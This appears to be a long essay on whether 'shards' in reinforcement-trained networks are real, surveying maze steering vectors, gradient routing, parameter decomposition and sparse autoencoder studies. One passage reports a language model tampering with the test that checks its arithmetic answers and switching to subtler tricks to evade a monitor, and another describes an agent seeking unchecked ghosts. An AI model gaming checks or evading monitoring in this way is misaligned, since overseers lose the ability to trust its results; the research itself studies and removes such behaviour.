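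The researchers made a top-right vector in a similar way to the cheese vector, by comparing a maze with a version in which the path extended further into the corner. Adding it made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the top-right vector at the same time, they got both effects, and were surprised that the two changes didn't interfere with each other.

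One reader asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to find cheese, when it might only record where the cheese is. Experiments with the cheese vector give this doubt some support. Subtracting the vector usually had the same effect on the mouse as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Unlike the baby, who learned most of its world model without any juice, this network learned everything from reward, so its training history gives no reason to separate knowing where the cheese is from going there.

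### One shard, two or eleven

By Pope and Turner's definition, the network may have only one shard, because all its rewards came from cheese in the top-right block. Someone who wants two shards could instead divide the reinforcement history into early and late steps in each maze. Early on, reward strengthened moves towards the top right, wherever in the block the cheese was, and in the last few steps it strengthened moves towards the cheese. Whether these count as similar reinforcement events again depends on the cut-off.

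The network's behaviour suggests two shards, one for the cheese and one for the corner. One of the theory's developers wrote that the team had looked for shards and, he thought, found them, and that separate channels such as 55 and 42 were examples of subshards. On this reading, the eleven cheese-tracking channels are some of the subshards of a single cheese shard. The paper describes the network's goal representations as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable" but doesn't count shards.

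These descriptions are useful for different things. Someone who assumes that the mouse always goes to the cheese will be right in 71.4% of the mazes, but can influence the mouse only by moving the cheese. Someone who assumes two goals can predict many of the exceptions, and has a reason to try weakening one goal without changing the other. An experimenter can use a list of the 11 channels to find which of the 32,768 activations to change to send the mouse to a particular square, which nobody could work out from the two-goal description. Picking the 11 channels out of 128 takes only about 51 bits, but the list can't be used to predict which way the mouse will turn.

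*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) uses the example of a mouse looking for cheese to argue that nobody can measure goals objectively. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that several such interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context, and that a measurement shows only how well a model fits a system. A defender of real patterns can accept nearly all of this and point out that a model of the maze network fits worse if it leaves out the corner goal.

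The circuitry gives realism some support, because the two vectors change different behaviour and work together. But each vector works in only one direction, the cheese-tracking channels do other things as well, and nobody has located the circuits for the corner goal. No known set of weights belongs to only one of the goals. So far, the circuitry gives a reason to distinguish two influences, but not to expect a determinate boundary between them.

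Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that very different weights can serve the same goal. This would be a problem for a realist who hoped to recognise a cheese shard in any network by its weights, but it doesn't undermine the maze study, which examined activations in a single network.

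### Why behaviour should splinter

In 2022, the AI researcher Beren Millidge raised the earlier question of why behaviour should splinter into shards. He took shard theory to predict that training produces loosely connected circuits, each favouring a behaviour that earned reward in the past. He could imagine two alternatives. The circuits might all be so intertwined that the network is really one big circuit, which seemed closer to the truth for some image-recognition networks. Or the network might first compute where to go and then go there, in which case any separate parts would be in its perception rather than its behaviour. He noted that hardly anyone had looked inside a reasonably large network trained by reward.

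The maze study looked inside a network, and its results lie somewhere between these possibilities. If the network were one big circuit, it would be surprising that the experimenters could weaken one goal while strengthening the other. But the channels they found represent a place rather than a move, which fits Millidge's suggestion about perception. The study also doesn't explain why the network learned two goals. Another reader attributed this to the narrow training and predicted that the mouse would nearly always have found the cheese if training had sometimes put it in the bottom right as well. The 13 networks can't settle this, because their training regions were all in the same corner. Two more networks, trained with cheese only within a one-by-one or two-by-two block, didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right area at all, so the number of goals depends on the training.

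A better explanation comes from Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 298 agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, some with a single goal, such as a red cross, and some with one goal followed by another. They then gave the agents a choice between two objects, using 276 different pairs. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, and Brown and Young could predict many of them from the training alone. Their model gives each object a value:

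v = φ · S w

Here φ lists the object's colour and shape, and w contains ten numbers, one for each feature, that change during training. The table S specifies how quickly agents learn to value each feature and how much training on one feature affects the value of others. The higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to choose it.

In this model, an agent that learns to find red crosses comes to value red things and crosses separately instead of acquiring a single red-cross goal, and it usually values the shape more than the colour. One kind of reward could have given the mouse two goals in the same way, since every rewarded situation had two prominent features, cheese and the top-right corner.

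The model also supports the real-pattern view, because it uses the same 57 settings for all 298 agents, and settings fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. But S doesn't keep the features separate, because training on one can raise or lower the value of another. Brown and Young also didn't look inside the agents, used only one type of network and trained each agent only once, so they can't tell whether each feature has its own circuits.

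Millidge had also asked what it would mean for shards to compete. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a clear case of competition in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Of its 96 channels, 59 store planned moves. When two planned routes conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Erasing what those 59 channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of puzzles the network solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%. The competition is between routes, though, and most of the channels stand for directions of movement. Dividing the network by its most easily recognised parts would give units such as "push the box left" instead of goals.

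Attraction to a useless object is not enough to show that an agent has a shard. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate a grid to a goal square. When they added a key but no door for it to open, the model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. This looks like the mouse's attraction to the corner, but we don't know of any past rewards that caused it. The model may simply have been trained on many texts in which keys are useful.

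The researchers also trained probes, which are small programs for reading particular information from a network's activations. Before the model reasoned about its next move, the probes recovered a rough map of the grid and plans several moves long. Afterwards, the activations contained less information about the map and more about the next move. A way of dividing up the model that fits at the start of a decision may therefore fit less well at the end.

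### Building a boundary during training

Researchers can also decide where a boundary should go before training starts. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, did this by controlling which examples change which weights. In terms of the REINFORCE rule, they multiply the gradient by a mask m:

θ ← θ + α · R · m · ∇θ log π(a | s)

The mask has one entry for each weight. An entry of 1 lets the weight change as usual, and an entry of 0 keeps it fixed. The mask can differ for each example, and it doesn't affect how the network calculates its output.

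Turner co-wrote the study, and one of its experiments resembles a tidier version of the maze. An agent moves around a five-by-five grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, and the researchers want it to go to the diamond. They can tell which of the two it reached in only some of the attempts, and the agent can see in advance which squares they can check. When they trained an agent in the ordinary way, with a penalty for ghosts they could check and a reward for everything else, it learned to avoid those ghosts and go to nearby ghosts that they couldn't check.

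For gradient routing, the researchers gave the agent a diamond module, a ghost module, and a gate that sets how much each one contributes. When they could see that the agent had reached the diamond, they updated only the diamond module and trained the gate to use it. They did the same with the ghost module when they could see that the agent had reached the ghost. After all other attempts, they updated the whole network as usual. At the end of training, they used the diamond module alone, and the agent headed for diamonds even where nobody could check. With 5% of squares open to checking, this worked about as well as the other methods did with 30%.

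Surprisingly, these few labels were enough even though most updates still went to both modules. Cloud and colleagues propose an explanation they call absorption. Once the labelled attempts have made one module good at reaching ghosts, that module also contributes when the agent reaches a ghost in an unlabelled attempt. This makes the rest of the network less likely to learn the same thing. They saw something similar in a language model when they confined what it learned from the word "California" to one activation in each of several layers. Those activations also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

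In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) measured how well such a boundary holds. They trained language models on stories in English and Spanish and reserved a small part of each model for Spanish. Unlabeled Spanish text mostly changed the reserved part, as absorption predicts, but some of what the models learned from it leaked into the rest. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. These models learned by predicting text rather than from reward, so the Spanish part isn't a shard, but the result suggests that engineered boundaries may hold better in larger networks.

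The most relevant follow-up for shards is Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They trained an 8-billion-weight language model on arithmetic puzzles that it could solve honestly or by tampering with the test that checked its answer. An automatic monitor caught only the crudest tampering. When the researchers penalised what the monitor caught, the model switched to a subtler trick and cheated in about 26% of its attempts. They then added two sets of new units to the model and let the attempts that the monitor caught change only one set, while all other attempts changed both. During training the model used crude tampering in up to 38% of its attempts, but when the researchers deleted the set reserved for cheating, the cheating almost disappeared. The model also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles honestly than before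 this training.

As a control, the researchers trained both sets on every attempt and then deleted one. The model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the cheating in the main experiment had ended up in one place because the researchers had put it there.

### A kind or an artefact

The set of units reserved for cheating has much of what a realist requires of a shard. It has a definite boundary and a known history of rewards, and deleting it removes a particular behaviour. The 46 storage files that Turner jokingly counted as shards have only the definite boundary.

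A realist can accept a boundary that people made. Chemists first obtained technetium by making it, and it is as much an element as gold. The problem for the realist is that Cloud and colleagues could have chosen a different boundary, giving one module the attempts that ended in the left half of the grid and the other module those that ended in the right half. If that had worked just as well, the boundary between diamonds and ghosts would be an artefact of their choice. It would still be a real pattern, because anyone could use it to predict what deleting a module would do.

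Absorption is the realist's best argument because engineers choose the labels but not what else gathers in the same place. In the language model, for example, Oregon ended up with California although no engineer put it there. But Ward and colleagues found only weak evidence of absorption in their own experiments. They suggest that subtler tricks may have failed to appear because a model that already earns full reward by crude tampering gains little from trying anything else. In that case, the set reserved for cheating would contain little beyond what they put there.

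An experimenter could test the realist's argument by labelling an awkward group, such as diamonds on the left and ghosts on the right, and checking which module learns to reach the remaining diamonds and ghosts. If diamonds on the right ended up in the same module as diamonds on the left, that would suggest that the network groups diamonds together independently of the labels. If the modules followed the experimenter's labels, the realist would have to look for boundaries in networks that nobody had divided in advance.

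## A proposal to compute shards from training updates

Jacob Drori suggested a way to look for such boundaries in a short 2025 post, *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*. An experimenter would record how a network's weights change during reinforcement learning, then have a program search the record for recurring changes, which Drori would call shards. Unlike the researchers who worked with diamonds and ghosts, the experimenter would not have to label attempts beforehand.

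### From a definition to a program

Drori fills the gaps in Pope and Turner's definition with "somewhat-arbitrary definitions" of its main terms, to get quickly to something a programmer could code.

| In the 2022 definition | Drori's replacement |
|---|---|
| Contextually activated computations | Directions in parameter space |
| Reinforcement events | Updates to the weights |
| Similar | In the same cluster of updates |

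Parameter space has one dimension for each weight, so a direction in it specifies how much to change each weight relative to the others. Moving the weights in a given direction may affect behaviour only in certain contexts. For example, changing a weight that multiplies a cheese-tracking activation makes no difference while that activation is zero.

Drori isn't sure when two rewards are similar, but updates are lists of numbers, and a program can sort those into clusters. One update should be able to belong to several clusters, and Drori suspects that updates are sums of simpler parts. A sparse autoencoder allows for both. This is a small network that learns to rebuild each item of data from a few entries in a large learned dictionary:

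Δθₜ ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_K d_K

Here Δθₜ is the change in the weights at step t. The directions d₁ to d_K form a dictionary shared by all steps, and f₁ to f_K are the amounts of each direction in that step's update. Training the dictionary reduces the error in reconstructing the updates and keeps most of the f's at zero. Each direction is then a shard, and its cluster is the set of updates where its f is not zero.

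This handles the smoothie that resembled both juice and a milkshake, because an update can belong to two clusters. It also removes the need for a similarity cut-off, but the experimenter still has to choose the size of the dictionary and how strongly to penalise using many directions at once.

Drori uses a training update in place of a reinforcement event, but the two don't match exactly. Language model training usually combines many attempts in one update, and Adam, the standard optimizer, also carries over part of the gradients from earlier steps. One update may therefore mix different kinds of reward. An experimenter could avoid this by recording a separate gradient for each attempt.

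### Three obstacles

Drori lists three possible problems. Storing enough updates could take too much memory, since 10,000 updates for a model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, would fill 160 terabytes. The autoencoder would also be enormous, because a dictionary of 1,000 directions for that model would contain 8 trillion numbers. Finally, about 100 directions may be too few to rebuild an update accurately.

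Drori suggests saving memory by studying a small part of the network, or by training the autoencoder during reinforcement learning and keeping only the latest updates. L3D, an existing method for finding directions in parameter space, shrinks the autoencoder by storing its directions in compressed form. The third problem may not arise if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens or weakens a few circuits that a language model already has. As evidence that updates are simple, Drori cites a study of which weights change.

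*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights stayed the same, to within a small tolerance. Only 6% to 15% stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. When the researchers repeated two training runs and updated only the weights that had changed the first time, they got models nearly identical to the originals.

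The finding supports Drori's proposal less than it seems to. Updates that each change only 1% of the weights could still require a huge dictionary if every update changed a different, unrelated 1%. One direction is enough to describe updates that change every weight, if they always change the weights in the same proportions. Mukherjee and colleagues also measured the total change over a whole training run, whereas Drori's proposal requires the individual steps.

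The individual steps are sparse partly because of rounding. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights look unchanged after each step, although about 99% of the gradient's entries are not zero. Models usually run on 16-bit numbers, and a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight is lost in rounding. A weight of 0.01 has to move by about 0.00004 before the change shows, which takes about 13 typical steps of 0.000003 in the same direction. The sparsity disappears if training uses 32-bit numbers throughout. An experimenter who recorded the updates before rounding would find almost every weight changing at almost every step.

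A different measurement is more encouraging. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) split the total change in each weight matrix into parts of rank one, the simplest kind of matrix. They kept only the largest part from each matrix and scaled it up to the size of the whole change. Models changed only by these parts averaged about 99% of the fully trained models' reasoning performance. Mukherjee and colleagues had found that the changes have nearly the highest rank possible, but rank counts every part equally, however small. One part per matrix is enough for reasoning scores, but the tests wouldn't reveal a smaller part that made the model ruder, for example.

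Even if a dictionary worked for one training run, it might not work for the next. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the changes in two models trained with reinforcement learning are almost at right angles in each layer, as expected of two unrelated directions.

### The closest experiment so far

Nobody seems to have published the experiment that Drori proposed. The closest work is *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026), which applied the same kind of dictionary learning to supervised fine-tuning. Rosser fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 pairs of instructions and responses, using a small add-on with 2.2 million weights. For each pair, Rosser calculated the direction in which the add-on's weights would move to improve the model's performance on that response, and compressed it to 6,800 numbers. Dictionary learning then produced a set of 500 directions, or "atoms", from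 the compressed data.

Rosser tested whether each atom picked out similar examples by measuring how closely the examples' original gradients agreed, with 1 as the maximum score. Only 5 atoms scored above 0.5, and 457 scored below 0.1. The top five stood for short factual answers, grammar correction, yes-or-no questions, simple arithmetic and sorting things into categories. They grouped examples by the kind of task, such as arithmetic, rather than by topic, such as history, which is roughly what one would hope for from a method for finding computations.

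The atoms also affected behaviour. Moving the weights along one of them raised the share of answers with bulleted lists from 33% to 94%, and moving them the other way reduced it to zero. How well an atom groups examples is a poor guide to how much control it gives. The bulleted-list atom scored only 0.103 for agreement, while the yes-or-no atom scored 0.647 but could raise its behaviour by only 12 percentage points.

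Rosser's results don't suggest a natural number of atoms. Three of the top 50 atoms were for grammar correction and five were for code generation. When Rosser made the penalty for using atoms ten times weaker, a typical atom covered about 2,500 examples instead of 100, and when the penalty was ten times stronger, the program used no atoms. The examples also came without rewards, so even the best atoms aren't shards.

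### Taking apart a finished network

For the computations themselves, Drori draws on parameter decomposition, which splits a trained network's weights into components of which only a few are needed on any one input. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a version called attribution-based parameter decomposition, or APD. It writes the whole list of weights, θ, as a sum:

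θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

APD optimises the components to add up to the original weights, to reproduce the network's output on a given input using as few of them as possible, and to be individually simple, as measured by the ranks of their matrices. Without the simplicity condition, one component could be the entire network.

For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It keeps the k components with the largest estimated effects and adjusts them until they reproduce the output without the rest.

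A decomposition can meet these conditions without showing how the original network works. Someone could take several unrelated networks that each perform one of the original's tasks, then add a final component that makes all the components sum to the original. One component would be enough for each task. Braun and colleagues therefore also require that removing any combination of the unused components, wholly or partly, leaves the output unchanged. In practice, APD only estimates whether this holds.

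The researchers tested APD on small networks for which they knew what to expect. One compresses 5 inputs into 2 numbers and then recovers them, and another compresses 40 into 10. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports that APD found a component for each input. These components pointed in almost exactly the right direction but were about 7% to 11% too small. In a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, APD found a component for each function, though some components also computed part of a second function. This happened more often when the neurons were spread over two layers.

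APD took a lot of compute to run and was very sensitive to its settings. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* presents a 2025 successor, stochastic parameter decomposition. It trains small networks to predict how much of each component can be removed, then removes random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. On the network with 5 inputs, the researchers allowed 20 components. Five matched the inputs and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. A realist can cite this as good evidence, because the method found the right number of components without being given it. The method also worked on three-layer networks that APD couldn't handle reliably.

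In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) moved on to a small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their adversarial version searches for the most damaging removals instead of relying on random ones. They allowed 38,912 rank-one components, and about 10,000 stayed in use. On average, the model needed 205 components at each position in a text. They also used the components to change how the model predicts emoticons.

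Their decomposition is far from exact. With only the components it supposedly needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. A short search found no combination of the other components whose removal did much harm, but a search of 160 steps found combinations whose removal changed the output drastically. The model had learned from text rather than reward, so these components aren't shards.

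### Which choices are canonical

Parameter decomposition comes close to a working test for real patterns. Braun and colleagues propose to define a network's mechanisms as the components that give the shortest total description of its behaviour, averaged over inputs. A neuron-by-neuron description is accurate, but they reject it as unnecessarily long and say it fails to carve the network "at its joints". A realist about natural kinds would use the same phrase, but in this proposal the joints are the divisions that give the shortest description.

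Listing which of the language model's 9,972 active components are needed at one position takes 9,972 bits if the list gives a yes or no for each, but only about 1,440 bits if it just has to pick out 205 of them. The components themselves must also be described, and the number of bits this takes depends on how precisely one wants to know the weights.

Lee Sharkey, who worked on all three methods, said in AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* that he considers it essential to split the weights into directions that add up to the original network. He was happy to replace the gradient estimates and the measure of simplicity, which treats layers as special for no deep reason. He also wanted to get rid of k, the setting for how many components are active at once. In the toy models, the researchers could search for a value of k that gave the answer they expected, but they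 couldn't do that with a network they didn't already understand.

Filan asked whether they could make such choices by looking for the shortest description. Sharkey replied that one first has to fix other quantities, such as the permitted error and the simplicity of the components. He thought there might be no single best decomposition, only a set of decompositions that can't be improved on one quantity without getting worse on another.

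He also hadn't decided whether such methods discover the true mechanisms or just construct the most convenient explanation. Even for a hand-designed network, he thought, the designer's account might be better than the alternatives only because it is shorter and simpler. Bushnaq and colleagues likewise note that one would first have to accept that true mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

Filan gave the example of a car, whose steering wheel and speedometer are both in use whenever it is moving, so the method might count them as one component. Sharkey answered that it depends on what one wants the car to do. If the aim is only to get from A to B and the driver ignores the speedometer, removing it changes nothing. The brakes are easier to separate because many stretches of road don't require them. Filan concluded that one should look at a wide range of situations before deciding that two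 things are one component. The same would apply to a child who had only ever had juice when a grandparent was there.

Bushnaq and colleagues found a case in which the number of components depended on how they defined simplicity. In one theoretical network, 64 tiny circuits fall into eight groups, and only one circuit is active at a time. The circuits in each group still sum to a matrix of rank one, so eight components do as well as 64 on the original measures. To favour the division into 64, the researchers added a penalty for components that are often active, but they aren't confident that this is the best choice.

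### Two shards or three

To see how penalties like these determine the number of shards, suppose a network has only two weights. A reward for juice changes them by (1, 0), a grandparent's smile changes them by (0, 1), and juice from a smiling grandparent changes them by (1, 1).

Rebuilding these updates from a dictionary of two directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), takes four uses, because the last update needs both. Adding (1, 1) to the dictionary makes three directions, but each update then needs only one. Suppose the penalty is a for each stored direction and b for each use.

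| | Two directions | Three directions |
|---|---|---|
| Each update occurs once | 2a + 4b | 3a + 3b |
| Each update occurs 100 times | 2a + 400b | 3a + 300b |
| Once, with a = 20 and b = 1 | 44 | 63 |
| 100 times, with a = 20 and b = 1 | 440 | 360 |

If each update occurs once, three directions give a lower total only when a is less than b. If each occurs 100 times, they give a lower total whenever a is less than 100b. The number of shards therefore depends on a, b and the data, and follows by arithmetic once these are given. Four directions never give the lowest total, because a fourth would add to it without reducing any other part.

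The penalties can be set to suit the user's needs. An auditor who has to examine every direction by hand will set a high penalty for each direction added to the dictionary. An engineer who has to explain thousands of separate updates may prefer a larger dictionary that keeps each explanation short.

If we tolerate errors, we could reduce the number to one. The direction (1, 1) alone accounts for three quarters of the updates' total squared length, so it may be enough for a rough summary, much as one direction per matrix was enough for Cai and colleagues.

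There can also be ties if the program may subtract directions as well as add them. It can then store (1, 0) and (1, 1) and rebuild the smile as (1, 1) − (1, 0). The total is also 2a + 4b, so there would be two shards but no fact about which two. Standard sparse autoencoders only add directions, so they don't allow this tie. Even with subtraction, the tie would disappear if the updates weren't equally common, because the total is lowest when the program doesn't store the rarest one.

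### Whether one set of costs could be privileged

A realist might say that a and b aren't ours to choose, because we can measure both in bits. For the 300 updates, stating which of three directions each update uses takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, which makes 475 bits in all. With two directions, we have to state whether each update uses each direction. Each is used in two thirds of the updates, so this takes about 0.92 bits per direction for each update, or 551 bits in all. Three directions are better if storing the third takes fewer than about 75 bits.

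The number of shards still depends on how we encode the updates. If we store each coordinate as a 16-bit number, a direction takes 32 bits and there are three shards, but with 64-bit numbers it takes 128 bits and there are only two. A more efficient code could also use the fact that every update contains at least one of the two directions. It would need only 475 bits to record the uses, and having three directions would no longer save any bits.

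The realist could instead appeal to unlimited data, which also made the choice of language matter less for bar code. If the overhead of each description stays fixed as the data grows, the description with three directions is eventually the best, whatever a is. But by the same reasoning, every combination of directions that keeps recurring would also become a shard. Ten basic directions could then produce up to 1,023 shards, which is more than most realists would want.

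The finished network may also not be enough to identify the shards, because different updates can produce the same weights. After 100 updates of each kind, both weights have risen by 200. If the child had always had juice from a smiling grandparent, 200 updates of (1, 1) would have produced the same network, and one direction would have been enough. Pope and Turner can accept that identical networks have different shards, since they define shards partly by their history. But parameter decomposition uses only the finished network and its inputs, so with the same inputs it would treat the two networks alike. Drori's two sources of directions, the updates and the finished weights, may therefore give different directions.

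The realist's best hope is that a real training record would yield the same shards whether a was ten times b or ten thousand times b. Similarly, the exact cut-off wouldn't matter if there were a wide gap in the similarity scores. Rosser's atoms weren't stable in this way, but they came from supervised fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning concentrates its changes in fewer directions, so a dictionary of reward updates might be more stable.

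## Network units that split into smaller units

Researchers have tested how much the size of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary matters, using language models' activations rather than training updates. Each dictionary entry is a direction in the activations, usually called a feature, and researchers label it by reading the texts that activate it. Some of them hoped that a large enough dictionary would list a model's true features. If it did, a realist could reasonably hope for a true list of shards too.

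Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, made this hope precise enough to test. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks into smaller ones).

### Bigger dictionaries

Researchers compared eight autoencoders for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features. They copied features one at a time from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. If the smaller autoencoder rebuilt the activations more accurately, the new feature had supplied missing information. If the rebuilt activations became less accurate, the new feature overlapped with existing ones, and the autoencoder was adding the same information twice.

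The larger autoencoder's dictionary of 1,536 features has one for the phrase "make sure", and the smaller autoencoder's dictionary of 768 has nothing like it. When the phrase comes up, the smaller autoencoder's error rises by 0.59, twice as much as the larger one's. In all, 657 of the 1,536 features had no close match in the smaller dictionary.

Other features had split. In an example from earlier work, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as text, became three features in a larger dictionary, including one for letters and another for digits. But Leask and colleagues also found features in larger dictionaries that were combinations, each closely resembling several features in a smaller dictionary.

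They explain this with pictures of coloured shapes, using three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, so describing a blue square takes two features. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination, so describing a blue square takes only one. The penalty for using many features at once therefore favours the larger dictionary.

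This penalty counts active features, not bits. If every colour occurs equally often with every shape, stating the colour takes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits and stating the shape takes another 1.58. Picking one of the nine combinations takes the same total, log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits, but requires storing three more directions. Dennett's test therefore favours the six separate colour and shape features, and the "blue square" feature exists because of the penalty.

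### Taking Einstein apart

To test whether real features were combinations of this kind, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the first one's dictionary. It learned to rebuild each of the 49,152 features from a smaller dictionary of 2,304 parts, using about four parts per feature.

One of the 49,152 features is active when a text mentions Albert Einstein. The second autoencoder rebuilt it from parts for science and scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, Germany, electricity, and words that start with a capital E. A feature for rugby broke into parts that included sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with R. The researchers gave a language model descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick which of five features they came from. It was right in 73% of 1,000 trials, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

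The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary autoencoder with a dictionary of about the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that features in large dictionaries are often not atomic. But the parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the features, so this list doesn't fully describe the Einstein feature.

Einstein differs from the blue square because his parts occur together far more often than by chance. Picking six of the 2,304 parts takes about 58 bits, while picking one of the 49,152 features takes about 16. If we ignore the amount of each part, storing the combination once saves bits from the second mention of Einstein onwards. Both the whole and its parts can then be real patterns, as with the family shard and its subshards.

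The parts don't form a strict hierarchy, though. The part for scientists presumably also belongs to features for other scientists, and the part for Germany to features for German cities. If subshards are shared in the same way, it may be a mistake to ask which shard each one belongs to, and Ruth's habit of lending her brother money could be typical.

Leask and colleagues advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and use whichever suits the task, which fits the real-pattern view. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, and they are unsure whether canonical units exist.

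### The same data with a different random seed

Purposes can't explain the next result. An autoencoder starts training with random numbers that depend on a setting called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. They matched the features from two runs so that the pairs were as similar as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its direction was within about 45 degrees of its partner's. This standard is generous, but unrelated directions would still fail it because they are almost at right angles.

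The two runs shared 42% of their features when the dictionaries held about 32,000 features for a small language model, Pythia 160M, but only 30% when they held about 131,000 features for a larger model, Llama 3 8B. Even across nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run. Some of these features had a clear meaning. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another run responded to stray characters inside longer, often foreign, words.

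Paulo and Belrose recommend looking for "useful ways of cutting up the activation space" instead of a universal list. But nobody chose the Supreme Court feature for its usefulness. The purpose, data, model and dictionary size were all the same, and only a random number determined which of two dictionaries was produced. A defender of real patterns has to treat the two dictionaries as tied, like Jones and Brown, and show that both describe the activations about equally well.

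In a much larger study, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found limits to how far these ties extend. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2 using different seeds. About 52% of the features in a run reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features often responded to superficial things such as a particular string of letters.

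The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the activations in every run, so they were not simply noise. One explanation is that each run divides the same region differently, as two surveyors might lay differently rotated grids over the same field. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this explanation with artificial data built from 100 known features. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions, and the autoencoders found them in nearly every run. The other 20 all lay in one plane. Features in that group reappeared only about a quarter of the time, but the plane itself reappeared much more reliably.

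Some features may also be pieces of something continuous. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) show in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that an autoencoder can represent a continuous concept either with a small group of directions that together contain all of it, or with many features that each cover a short stretch. For example, one dictionary might divide the time of day into morning, afternoon and night, and a bigger one might divide it into hours, but nothing about the day itself would make either division the right one.

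### Eighty-five circuits for one small task

In a large model, researchers could always have missed the right answer. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, avoided this problem by studying networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example, a network with two inner layers of three units each, computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

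They tested every circuit in this network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then interpreted the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as AND and OR. On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations that fitted its activations, for a total of 45,543. They also worked in the other direction. They started with two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

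The problem was worse in bigger networks. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the inner layers grew from two units to five. Networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer interpretations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but there was no clear further drop beyond four functions. In a network that told handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

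*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that there is bound to be more than one interpretation, because interpretations depend on a chosen level of abstraction. That variety is harmless, but Méloux and colleagues still found conflicting interpretations when they held fixed the level of abstraction, the behaviour to explain and the standards for explaining it.

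This is a problem for anyone who says that choosing a question and a tolerance for error settles the number of shards. One reply is that the standards were too weak. A circuit can compute XOR by itself without being what the network relies on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a network in which two units, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either unit alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and the two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smaller one doesn't help. But if an experimenter forces B to 1 while the input is 0, the full network outputs 1 and the circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Under such interventions, only the circuit that contains both units matches the network.

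Méloux and colleagues agree that stricter causal standards might help, but doubt that simplicity alone would. They also mention the pragmatic view that having many explanations may not matter if each lets people predict and control the network. For shards, that view is acceptable only if the competing divisions give the same control.

Later work disagrees about this. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different circuits that carry out the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that the circuits it obtained from different, equally defensible methods of analysis could not stand in for each other. In the first case, choosing a circuit is like choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius, but in the second, an engineer who picked the wrong circuit could get the wrong result.

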